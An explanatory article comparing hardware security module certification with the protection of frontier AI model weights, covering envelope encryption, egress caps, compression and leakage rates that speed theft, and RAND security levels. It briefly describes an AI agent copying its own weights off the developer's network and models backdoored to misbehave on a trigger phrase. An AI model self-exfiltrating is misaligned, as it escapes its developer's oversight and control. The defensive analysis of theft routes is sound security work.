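# Hardware security module certification and the protection of frontier AI model weights

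## What hardware security modules do and why they are compared with weight protection

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device that generates, stores and uses cryptographic keys without releasing them in readable form. Some HSMs are cards inside a server, some are separate boxes on a network, and cloud companies rent out access to theirs. HSMs are commonly used for payment systems, digital identity and public key infrastructure (the certificates that let a browser check that a website is genuine), according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry.

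People who work on AI security now want something similar for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A company that sells access to a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, has to use the weights constantly without letting anyone take a copy. HSMs solve that problem for keys. It is less clear how much of the solution transfers to weights, because a model is very different from a key.

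### Why a copied key is enough

A cryptographic key is a number, usually a few hundred to a few thousand bits long, that controls an encryption or signing method. The standard methods are public, so the secrecy of an encrypted file depends on the key alone, and a thief who copies the key can read everything encrypted with it.

A software company signs its updates with a private key, and customers' computers use the matching public key to check each signature, installing only updates whose signatures are valid. Someone who steals the private key can sign a malicious update, and those computers will accept it because its signature is also valid. The theft leaves the original key in place, so the company may not notice for a long time.

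To sign data, an ordinary server has to load the signing key into its memory, where anyone who controls the machine can read it. With an HSM, the server sends the data to the module, which computes the signature internally and returns only the result.

### One signing request, from login to signature

Many HSMs accept commands through PKCS #11, a common interface that lets the same program work with devices from different makers. OASIS, an industry standards body, maintains it, and the *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.1* (2023) is a recent edition. The interface has its roots in smart cards, which is why the documents call every such device a "token", including HSMs mounted in server racks. The *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 2.40* recommends smart cards for public-key cryptography because they provide a place to store the private key.

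The device has two kinds of user, a security officer and a normal user. The security officer initialises the device and sets the normal user's PIN. According to Cryptsoft's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, an online edition of the PKCS #11 text, only the normal user can then access the private keys, so setting up the device does not by itself let the security officer sign with it.

Suppose a software company's build server needs a signature on a new release.

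1. A program on the server opens a session with the HSM. The session starts out as a public one, with no access to private keys.
2. The program sends the normal user's PIN, and the HSM checks it. This login covers every session the program has open. In a worked example from Cryptsoft, one thread of a program logs in and the session that another thread opened earlier changes to a logged-in session too.
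3. The program searches for the signing key by name. The HSM returns a handle, a reference number that is useless for signing anywhere else.
4. The program sends the handle, its choice of signing method and the data. The data is usually a hash, a short fingerprint of the release, since the full file may be very large.
5. The HSM checks that the key's settings allow signing. The owner can also set a key so that the HSM requires the PIN again for each use, as Cryptsoft's *Private Key Objects* explains.
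6. The HSM computes the signature and returns it, and the program attaches it to the release.

The key's settings also determine whether it can leave the HSM. If the owner has marked the key as sensitive or non-extractable, the HSM will not output its secret parts in plaintext. Depending on the settings, the owner may still be able to export the key in encrypted form, for example to load it into a second HSM as a backup.

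The HSM stops an intruder from stealing the key, but not from misusing it. An intruder who takes over the build server can still ask for signatures, and because the login covers the whole program, malicious code inside that program may not even need the PIN. Misuse is a smaller problem than theft, though still a real one, because the company can end it by cutting the server off, whereas a stolen key would keep working until every customer's computer stopped trusting it.

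### The standard, the laboratory, the device and the ceremony

A buyer cannot tell by looking at an HSM whether it behaves as described above. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes HSMs as tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant, and cites FIPS 140-2 for the requirements. That standard's successor, FIPS 140-3, is the current US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, and grades them from Level 1 to Level 4.

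A vendor that wants to sell a module as compliant with the standard pays an accredited laboratory to test it. Government reviewers then examine the laboratory's report and, if satisfied, issue a validation, which officially confirms that the module meets the standard. The validation covers only the hardware and software inside a specific module boundary, which is what the laboratory tested.

A hardware security module must resist an attacker who has physical possession of it and tools to open it. Depending on its certification level, it may show signs afterwards that it was opened, or detect the opening as it happens and erase its secrets, which is called zeroization.

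These protections don't help if the key was already compromised when it was loaded into the HSM. If one technician generated it alone in a locked room, nobody else can rule out a second copy. Organisations with important keys therefore create and use them in a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure in which several people must act together. Security depends on both the device and the procedure, so a careless ceremony can leave someone else with a copy of the key even if the HSM is validated.

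### Weights, and the machines that use them

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, defines model weights as the learnable parameters of a deep neural network. Training sets their values. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, introduced the security levels that most later work uses and puts the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes.

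Inference means running the trained model to get an output, such as an answer to a user's question. It takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic on the weights, which AI companies do on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that are designed for that arithmetic. The weights have to be in the accelerators' memory during inference. In principle that keeps them inside data centres, but *Security*, a 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, noted that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops.

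A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor, built so that the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators, cannot read its memory. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software it is running. The owner of a secret can request an attestation from a distant machine, check it, and only then send the secret into the TEE. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, which the AI developer Anthropic wrote with the security company now called Irregular, describes two ways to apply this to models. Either the accelerator has TEE support, or a protected area on an ordinary processor acts as a bridge to it.

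For a thief, the most important similarity between weights and keys is that a copy does everything the original does. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Those figures are old, but they show how much a thief saves by paying only for inference. RAND counted two things a thief would still need, computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, and thought the architecture might be deducible from the weights.

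The thief would also escape the developer's rules. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda, cites research in which a small amount of further training removed a model's safeguards and left its abilities intact. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### Who drew the comparison

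HSMs come up in discussions of weights in two roles. They can hold the keys that encrypt the weights, and they can serve as the pattern for a new device that would hold and run the weights themselves. People often confuse the two roles, even though HSMs can hold the keys today and no existing product holds and runs the weights at the level of security RAND has in mind against its strongest attackers.

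The NSA guidance is mostly about holding keys. It advises organisations to encrypt stored weights and keep the encryption keys in an HSM, which decrypts on demand. For archived releases, it recommends keeping the keys in a different location from the encrypted files. It also recommends limiting access to the weights to a few privileged users under two-person control. In practice, an organisation would use envelope encryption: it encrypts the large weight file with a small data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that stays in the HSM.

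This advice is sound and not especially demanding. NSA (2024) announced it as support for owners of national security systems and for defence contractors that run AI systems built by others, so its intended readers are not the companies that train frontier models. However, the method does not depend on who trained the model.

The same document also suggests storing the weights themselves in an HSM, a protected vault or a separate restricted zone. Using an HSM this way seems less practical, because conventional HSMs are built for small secrets and small computations. An organisation that fit terabytes of weights inside one would still have to take them out to use them.

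An HSM takes part in every use of a signing key it holds, but once it has decrypted the data key and a server has used that key to decrypt the model weights, the HSM has no further influence over them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from an industry task force, that sensitive data must be unencrypted during computation, which makes the accelerator's compute cores an attractive target.

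RAND had already recommended closing this gap by developing "HSM-like devices" with an interface specialised for machine learning. Its benchmark for SL5, the level that should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, keeps weights on a completely isolated network. That works for storage but not for a model that has to answer customers over the internet, and RAND judged SL5 out of reach at the time.

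The 2026 draft standard spreads HSM features across the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues require a dedicated secure element for keys that the host computer cannot access, an identity fixed in the hardware at manufacture, and tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in plaintext. They require at least FIPS Level 3 for the encryptors on network links between sites, but they set no FIPS level for the accelerators' tamper protection and leave the mechanisms to each organisation's risk assessment.

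Gekker and colleagues go furthest, proposing a secure weight module (SWM), a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, run inference inside its own boundary and expose only a minimal set of commands. Nobody has built one, and they expect a full version to be several years from production. The experts they consulted ranked it eighth in importance among AI security priorities, but not among the ten most cost-effective. Those rankings seem about right, since the benefit would be large but development would be long and uncertain.

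Their most useful observation concerns research rather than hardware. They write that decades of cryptographic work made HSM operations provably safe, and that "no equivalent body of work yet exists for AI inference." The first claim is overstated, because the proofs cover the cryptographic methods, and researchers have still extracted keys from real HSMs by combining commands that the devices allowed. The second claim is correct and important. Cryptographers can give strong reasons why a properly made signature reveals nothing useful about the key. A model's answers do carry information about the model, and someone who collects enough of them can train an imitation, a technique known as distillation. Even a perfect enclosure that kept every weight inside could therefore let out much of the model's value through its answers.

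The protective enclosure can also be a whole facility rather than a module. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such a facility, with strict partitions and data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks it could be built now with proven technology. Such sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

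Anyone who protects weights, or judges a claim that weights are protected, needs to know which HSM practices carry over and what a certificate would and would not prove. Storing keys in an HSM plainly carries over, but the tamper-responding enclosure, the narrow interface and the key ceremony each need a separate argument. Even with a certificate, a developer could truthfully say that a validated FIPS Level 3 HSM guards the keys to its model while the decrypted model sits in the memory of thousands of accelerators, outside the boundary that the laboratory tested.

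## How a weight file differs from a cryptographic key

Consider a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. Its weight file takes up one terabyte (1 TB), or eight trillion bits. A strong modern encryption key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes, so the model is about 31 billion times the size of the key. One trillion is a realistic number: Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a range from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters for the largest models. (Pattern Labs is the company now called Irregular.)

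Size is the one big advantage that someone guarding weights has over someone guarding keys. In most other respects weights are harder to protect.

| | 256-bit key | 1 TB weight file |
|---|---|---|
| Time to send at 1 Gbit/s | Under a microsecond | 2.2 hours |
| Time to send at 1 Mbit/s | A quarter of a millisecond | 93 days |
| What each use involves | One small calculation inside one chip | Reading most or all of the file, unencrypted, across several accelerators |
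| Who needs direct access | Nobody, once the key is in an HSM | Inference and training systems, and researchers |
| What a thief wants | Whatever the key unlocks | The model itself |
| After a theft | The owner revokes and replaces the key | The owner cannot recall the copy |
| Half a copy | Usually worthless | Probably worth far less than a whole one |
| Secret alteration | The key stops working, so the owner soon notices | The model may seem normal and misbehave only in chosen situations |

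### Why size helps the defender

Sending 1 TB over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days, while sending the key takes about a quarter of a millisecond.

A defender can greatly slow the theft of weights by capping how fast data leaves the building. The company can still serve the model's answers under such a cap, because they are far smaller than the weights. An English word is about six bytes, so a 1 Mbit/s connection can carry about 20,000 words a second.

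The same limit on output rate is useless for protecting a key. For a 256-bit key to take 93 days to extract, the defender would have to limit output to one bit every 8.7 hours. A common type of signature made with a 256-bit key is 512 bits long, so an HSM under that limit would need about half a year to return one signature.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 Redwood Research blog post by Ryan Greenblatt, made an early case for capping outbound data. (Exfiltration means smuggling data out.) Greenblatt pointed out that defenders usually guard small things, such as source code or dissidents' emails, whereas weights are very large files. He suggested that a limit on total uploads might keep the weights in even if an attacker had completely taken over the inference servers. Few security measures offer that kind of protection, and a cap is simple to enforce.

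### The caps that developers and standards writers have adopted

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a stricter set of safeguards for models that might help people make the most dangerous weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the environments where weights reside. When unusual traffic suggests a theft, security systems can block it. The limit slows a thief down and makes the theft easier to spot.

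Anthropic called this control experimental, while most of the other new ones followed established practice. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would have great difficulty finishing the theft before being detected, even after an otherwise deep break-in. It also saw the controls as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary. Setting up the limits had an immediate benefit because it forced the company to work out how data was flowing out of its systems. Anthropic did not say what the limits were.

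In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put egress limits first among ten notable security controls, but said only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, lists the same ten controls. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness.

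In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping a developer's most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated zones inside a network that already has no outside connection. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how fast data can leave. They describe this as a hard cap that still holds if detection fails or an attacker bypasses the other defences. They give no figure and tell organisations to set the cap based on the model's size and the attacker they expect.

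The cap is the size of the model divided by the time a theft should take. If the developer wants stealing the 1 TB model to take a year, the cap is about 250 kilobits per second, or roughly 5,000 words a second. That is plenty for a research team reading text, but far too little for moving copies of the model. Thiergart and colleagues accept this limitation. Enclaves at different sites would have no network link to each other, and any transfer above the cap would have to go on encrypted physical media. They say that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under this rule, and list it as an open question.

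They also suggest ways to work within a tight cap. A developer can move data-intensive systems inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary, and can remove a model's intermediate reasoning and release only the final answer.

### What weakens the argument

The calculation assumes that the thief has to move the whole terabyte. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could compress the weights by 16 to 100 times. Those ratios start from weights stored in two bytes each. The example here uses one byte, so it would shrink by about 8 to 50 times, and the theft would take between 2 and 12 days at 1 Mbit/s instead of 93. The lower end of the range has better support because it comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that lost little accuracy on a standard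 test, while the highest ratios are projections for bigger models. A cautious defender should still plan for the highest ratio. To make a theft take a year, the cap would then have to fall to about 5 kilobits per second, or about 100 words a second shared by everyone using the enclave.

The calculation also assumes that legitimate traffic is small, which isn't true of a popular commercial service. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word that is 600 gigabytes, so OpenAI was sending out as much data as the example model contains about every 40 hours, in text alone. A cap that allowed this much traffic would also allow a quick theft. In the discussion under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reply defending the proposal described as a core assumption that a lab's total outflow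 for its most capable model would be of comparable scale to the weights, and called this reasonably likely. Thiergart and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the model is substantially larger than its outputs, and say that a developer needs other controls where this fails. Their assumption is easier to satisfy in their main use case, a lab using its best models internally for research.

Splitting traffic between data centres helps only if each one has its own cap and the defender adds the caps together. If a hundred sites hold the example model and each can send 1 Mbit/s, an intruder with access to all of them could collect a full copy in about 22 hours. Developers run their models in many places. Anthropic, for example, offered Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

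A thief inside the building doesn't need the network, since a 1 TB drive fits in a pocket. Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their analysis for this reason, and Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop insiders who have standing access to the weights.

A thief who wants to avoid notice has to hide the stolen weights in ordinary-looking answers, and a developer can test whether the model would really have produced those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that such checks could stretch a two-day theft to more than a year, though they would not be enough on their own. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves the alarm so that a developer can consult it after every response without accumulating false alarms. It still failed to detect some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token within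 250 responses.

Leaking the 1 TB model at 0.03 bits per token would take about 270 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,500, or a few long answers. A leak too slow to matter for the weights can therefore be fast enough to expose the key that encrypts them. If a thief already has an encrypted copy, perhaps from a lost backup drive, the cap on data leaving the data centre doesn't help, because the thief needs only the 32-byte key. A developer needs the cap to protect the unencrypted weights inside the building and an HSM to protect the keys to every encrypted copy outside it.

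### What happens to the weights during use

An HSM signs a server's request with one short calculation on a single chip. Producing one token from the example model can require reading up to a terabyte of weights. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token, but nearly all of them over many answers. Current accelerators typically have a few hundred gigabytes of memory, so each running copy of the model occupies several accelerators, and a popular service runs many copies.

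The accelerators need the weights unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference at the necessary scale and speed.

Some people also need to work with the weights directly, whereas nobody needs to look at a signing key. Thiergart and colleagues would keep training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour) inside the enclaves, where they would ban interactive coding and allow only tested and signed programs. That would be a big change for researchers used to trying an idea within minutes.

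### Envelope encryption, step by step

For the example model, envelope encryption works like this.

1. The developer's software generates a random 256-bit data key.
2. It encrypts the 1 TB weight file with the data key, using an ordinary processor.
3. It sends the data key to the HSM. The HSM encrypts it with a master key that never leaves the device, and returns the result, called a wrapped key.
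4. The software deletes the readable data key and stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights. Anyone who steals both still cannot read the weights.
5. When a server needs to run the model, it logs in to the HSM and sends the wrapped key. If the server has permission, the HSM unwraps the key and returns the data key.
6. The server decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators.

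The HSM handles about 32 bytes of secret data when the weights are encrypted and again when they are decrypted, and it never processes the terabyte of weights itself. The developer can copy the encrypted file to several sites without trusting the storage there. To change the master key, the developer only has to rewrap the data key, without re-encrypting the weights. Deleting the master key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, provided nobody has kept the data key.

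The protection stops at step 5, after which the server holds the data key, and soon the weights, in its own memory. An intruder who controls that server can take either. The HSM will log a key request from an authorised server, as it does every time the model starts.

An HSM could decrypt the whole weight file itself and keep the data key inside, but this would be slow because HSMs are made for small operations. At an assumed 100 megabytes a second, a round number rather than any product's rating, decrypting 1 TB would take 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. It would take 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. A company might accept three hours if it loaded the model only occasionally, but this would add very little protection because the HSM would still have to send the readable weights to the accelerators. Keeping the weights inside would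 mean running inference there, and at the assumed speed the HSM would take nearly three hours to read them once, for a single token.

The more promising change is to step 5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a key service that releases the data key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) with a valid attestation. In the strictest version, the accelerator has its own TEE and is the only place where the weights are decrypted. The server around it handles only encrypted data that it cannot decrypt, so an intruder on the server cannot read the weights. The accelerator's own memory still needs physical protection, which is a separate problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also leave insecure backups and the high-speed links between accelerators, two other weak points, out of their analysis.

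For models with dangerous capabilities, they suggest that a developer may want to keep the weights confidential from the start of training, so that even its own staff never have direct access. That would be the nearest equivalent to generating a key inside an HSM, but it would also make much of the research that Thiergart and colleagues list harder to do.

### After a theft

The owner of a stolen signing key can revoke it and create a new one, and the stolen key becomes less useful as more computers stop trusting it. The theft of an encryption key is harder to recover from. The owner can use a new key for new files, but the old key will always open any copies of the old files that the thief has.

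A thief who has copied a model's weights can run the model without anything more from the developer, so the developer cannot revoke access. Training a replacement model does not stop the stolen one from working. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic describes what a thief would gain as "persistent and unfettered access". The thief can also make a thousand copies in an afternoon, and the developer has no way to find out how many exist.

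Forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that let a developer trace a leaked copy to its source, are of limited help. Brown and colleagues tested them and found them cheap and reasonably robust. A watermark can help identify the culprit or fix the security flaw, but it cannot undo the leak.

Time also reduces the loss, at least commercially. RAND estimated that better algorithms roughly triple effective computing power each year, so a year after the theft a rival could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing. This is the main reason slowing a theft is so valuable, since a thief who needs two years may end up with a model that is hardly worth having. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so when much better models exist.

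Algorithmic insights, the techniques that make those gains possible, are even harder to contain than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. Bandwidth limits don't prevent such leaks. Weights, by contrast, are a file that a developer can keep on a few secured servers.

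### Who steals them, and what part of a copy is worth

People steal keys for what they unlock, such as bank transfers, private messages or the ability to sign malicious updates. Weights are valuable in themselves, and they attract rival developers and governments as well as criminals. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough against criminals but not against skilled government hackers.

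Attackers can also get at a model without stealing its weights, for example through distillation. In September 2026, US agencies accused China-based companies of using it against US frontier models (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises the company's worry that as developers close off such routes, through stricter customer checks and defences against imitation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. That seems right, so a developer that gets better at protecting its outputs should expect more attempts to steal its weights.

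Thiergart and colleagues also include the model itself as a possible thief, which has no equivalent for keys. An AI system working as an agent on the developer's own network might try to copy its weights elsewhere, which they treat as a form of insider threat. Many defences against state hackers, such as bandwidth caps, would also work here, but the draft has no measures designed for this case.

A thief who gets half of a 256-bit encryption key still has 128 bits to guess, which is far beyond any computer, although researchers can reconstruct some other types of key from a part. Half of a weight file is harder to value. Brown and colleagues assume that it is worth far less than the whole, which is plausible because the layers of a model depend on one another, but they did not test this. Developers also save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at intermediate stages of training.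 A checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as good as the final model, so it needs the same protection.

### Changing the asset without stealing it

If someone secretly changes one bit of a signing key, its signatures stop matching the public key and customers' computers reject the next update. An attacker would do better to replace the public key that customers trust. Preventing that is up to the software that stores the public key, not the HSM.

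An attacker who can alter the weights or the training data could produce a model that behaves normally in almost every test but does something harmful when its input contains a particular phrase. Nobody can find such a change by reading through a trillion weights.

HSMs can help detect tampering with a finished weight file. The developer can compute a hash of the file, sign it with a key in an HSM, and have every server check the signature before loading the model. Any later change to the file will make the check fail. But if an attacker interfered during training, the developer will sign the altered model and every server will accept it.

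The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing data-centre standards are a sound basis but do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. It also finds that the field has no common vocabulary for events such as tampering with a checkpoint or sabotaging a training run. An auditor following existing standards could therefore approve a developer's security without checking whether someone had altered the model.

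## Choosing the attacker and the security level

Before buying protection for model weights, a developer has to decide who is likely to attack and how much effort the protection should withstand. The answer depends partly on how quickly someone would respond to an attack, just as a safe that delays a burglar for twenty minutes is good enough if the police arrive in ten but of little use in an abandoned house.

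Governments and HSM makers have spent thirty years turning the choice of attacker and protection into numbered levels, and RAND published a similar scale for AI developers in 2024. The often-quoted level 3 means something different on each scale, because FIPS levels grade the features of a device and RAND levels specify the attacker that a whole organisation should be able to stop.

### Three editions of FIPS 140

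The original FIPS 140 covered only equipment that used DES, an early US encryption standard. In January 1994, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (FIPS 140-1) replaced it with requirements for all kinds of cryptographic modules. A working group of users and vendors had settled on four levels because it expected modules to secure data ranging from low-value administrative records to information that protects lives, in locations ranging from guarded facilities to completely unprotected ones. A buyer therefore chooses a FIPS level partly by location, since an HSM in a guarded vault may need less built-in physical protection than the same HSM in a shop.

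FIPS 140-2 followed in 2001, and NIST reviewed it after five years. According to NIST's FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), there was no consensus on moving forward with a new edition until a revised international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, appeared in 2012. FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019, and laboratories began testing against it a year later.

The new edition is only a few pages long because it refers readers to ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and to a companion standard for the tests, both of which cost money. A Federal Register notice (2019) lists 17 responses to a consultation on this plan, seven of which expressed concern that researchers and small organisations would struggle to get the text.

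NIST describes the main change in FIPS 140-3 as new requirements on non-invasive attacks, in which someone learns a secret without opening the device, for example by measuring its power use. These requirements have been slow to take effect. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* web page, updated in November 2025, still shows the revised test metrics for such attacks as a draft from 2021, and certificates commonly mark that area "not applicable". A buyer concerned about these attacks should check whether the laboratory tested for them.

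### What each FIPS level adds

FIPS Level 1 requires an approved encryption method and production-grade equipment, with no further physical protection. Encryption software on an ordinary PC can qualify.

FIPS Level 2 adds a requirement for evidence of tampering. The vendor fits pick-resistant locks, or seals or coatings that an intruder has to break to reach the keys. Users log in by role, so the module does not need to identify the individual operator. A broken seal helps only if somebody inspects it, and a thief who already has the key may not care whether the break is discovered.

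At FIPS Level 3, the module has to try to keep intruders away from the keys. NIST gave two examples in 1994: a strong enclosure that erases the secrets when someone removes a cover or opens a door, and a hard, opaque material that encases the circuits. Users have to identify themselves as individuals. Keys can enter or leave only in encrypted form, or in separate parts held by different people, none of whom can work out the key alone.

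FIPS Level 4 requires an envelope around the whole module. The envelope should detect penetration from any direction, including someone cutting through the case, and trigger zeroization. The module must also withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures, which an attacker might use to disrupt its defences. NIST considered such modules particularly useful in places with no physical protection. According to *SpaceTEE* (2017), a proposal for secure computers on small satellites, only 13 of 332 modules on NIST's list met Level 4's physical requirements.

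FIPS 140-3 keeps this outline but raises some requirements. FIPS Level 3 modules now also need protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, or tests showing that they fail safely, and FIPS Level 4 modules must check more than one form of identification. The higher levels also require more engineering work from the vendor, including documents that state what must be true before and after each component runs, according to the testing laboratory atsec (2019).

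*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), a paper on using radio waves to detect tampering, compares a module that has a removable cover and an internal tamper switch with one that has a constantly monitored envelope. It rates simple switches as weak against sophisticated attackers and the stronger products as costly and inflexible. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect thousands of accelerators, because the affordable option is weak against sophisticated attackers.

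### What the grade on a certificate covers

A laboratory grades a module separately in each of eleven areas, such as physical security, authentication, self-tests and the handling of keys. The overall level is the lowest of these grades, which is sensible because an attacker can pick the weakest area. A module with FIPS Level 4 physical security and FIPS Level 2 authentication is FIPS Level 2 overall, although its vendor can truthfully advertise the physical grade. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a vendor's guide, warns that the level in one area can differ from the overall level.

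The certificate applies to particular hardware and firmware versions. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* explains that a vendor can, under certain conditions, put several hardware models on one certificate. The vendor also decides where the module boundary runs. Under the 1994 rules, it could exempt parts inside the boundary if it showed that they did not affect security and documented the reason.

Every validated module has a published security policy with rules for operating it. Many modules can run in more than one mode, and the validation covers only the approved mode, with approved algorithms. An administrator can therefore put an HSM in a state its certificate doesn't cover by changing a setting, without touching the enclosure.

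NIST warns in FIPS 140-3 (2019) that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and makes the operator responsible for judging whether the protection is enough for the information's owner.

### Common Criteria and PCI HSM

*Anti-Tamper Radio* names FIPS 140 and Common Criteria as the two main certification schemes for devices that need physical security. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products of all kinds.

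The best-known figure in Common Criteria is the evaluation assurance level, or EAL, which runs from 1 to 7. *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021) gives the official names, from "functionally tested" at EAL 1 to a semi-formally verified design at EAL 6. As the names suggest, an EAL mostly reflects how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, so a product can have a high EAL even if its developer makes very limited security claims.

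A separate grade, for vulnerability analysis, measures resistance by the effort an attacker would need. Evaluators look for ways to defeat the product and give each attack points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access to the device and equipment it requires. Under the general method, an attack scores 25 if it takes an expert (6 points) two months (7), with sensitive design information (7), specialised equipment (4) and fairly easy access (1). To earn the top grade, a product must withstand every attack that scores less than 25. Evaluators use separate tables for smart cards and for HSM-like boxes, based on the same principle.

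This comes closer than FIPS to what a developer wants to know, but it still falls well short of covering the attacks a state could mount. More than six months of work scores 19 points and a team of several experts scores 8, for a total of 27 before counting equipment or inside knowledge. These are the highest scores for time and skill on the general scale, so a thousand experts working for years score the same on both as a handful working for seven months.

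Common Criteria certificates also depend on assumptions about the HSM's surroundings. The European profile for HSMs that create legally recognised electronic signatures requires the highest grade of vulnerability analysis, but it assumes that the HSM is kept in a protected place where only authorised staff can reach it.

The payment industry has its own standard, PCI HSM, for devices that handle card PINs and similar secrets. It covers the device's physical and logical security, and also how the manufacturer protects the device during production and delivery to the first site that uses it, because someone who alters a device before delivery doesn't need to defeat its enclosure afterwards. FIPS 140-3 also has a life-cycle area, but it deals mainly with how the vendor designs, documents and tests the module.

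PCI's approach, though designed for card payments, may be the most useful of the three for AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which assesses ways to enforce rules on AI hardware, rates a compromised supply chain as a more serious threat from states than laboratory attacks on individual chips. A backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacturing would affect an entire production run.

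### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND first sorted attackers' operations into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by their resources and skill. It then defined five security levels, each as the protection needed against one class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs for the weights |
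| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A restricted software interface to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
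| SL5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, mathematical verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

To decide which countermeasures each security level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting software flaws, wiretapping, bribery and armed break-ins. It asked experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker against an average technology company. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method it defends against. Eight methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a developer that stops at SL3 can reasonably leave out the defences against them.

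Because the list covers the whole organisation, a better HSM raises the security level only if the other defences also meet the higher level. A developer could replace a FIPS Level 3 HSM with a FIPS Level 4 one and remain just as exposed to a bribed engineer who has permission to load the weights.

RAND's scale rests on judgement, which is its weakness. Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and no laboratory issues SL3 certificates. RAND also words its claim for SL5 more cautiously. It says SL1 to SL4 systems can "likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

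The scores also date from 2024. Gekker and colleagues write that AI tools are speeding up the discovery of software flaws, which gives weaker groups abilities that RAND attributed only to stronger ones. A developer should therefore choose its security level based on what attackers can do now, and leave some margin.

### Why FIPS Level 3 is not SL3

The 1994 edition of FIPS 140 mentions "hackers, organized crime, economic competitors" as possible attackers, and the 2019 edition replaces organised crime with political activists. Neither list includes a foreign government. Both editions cover only unclassified information and state that the aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it.

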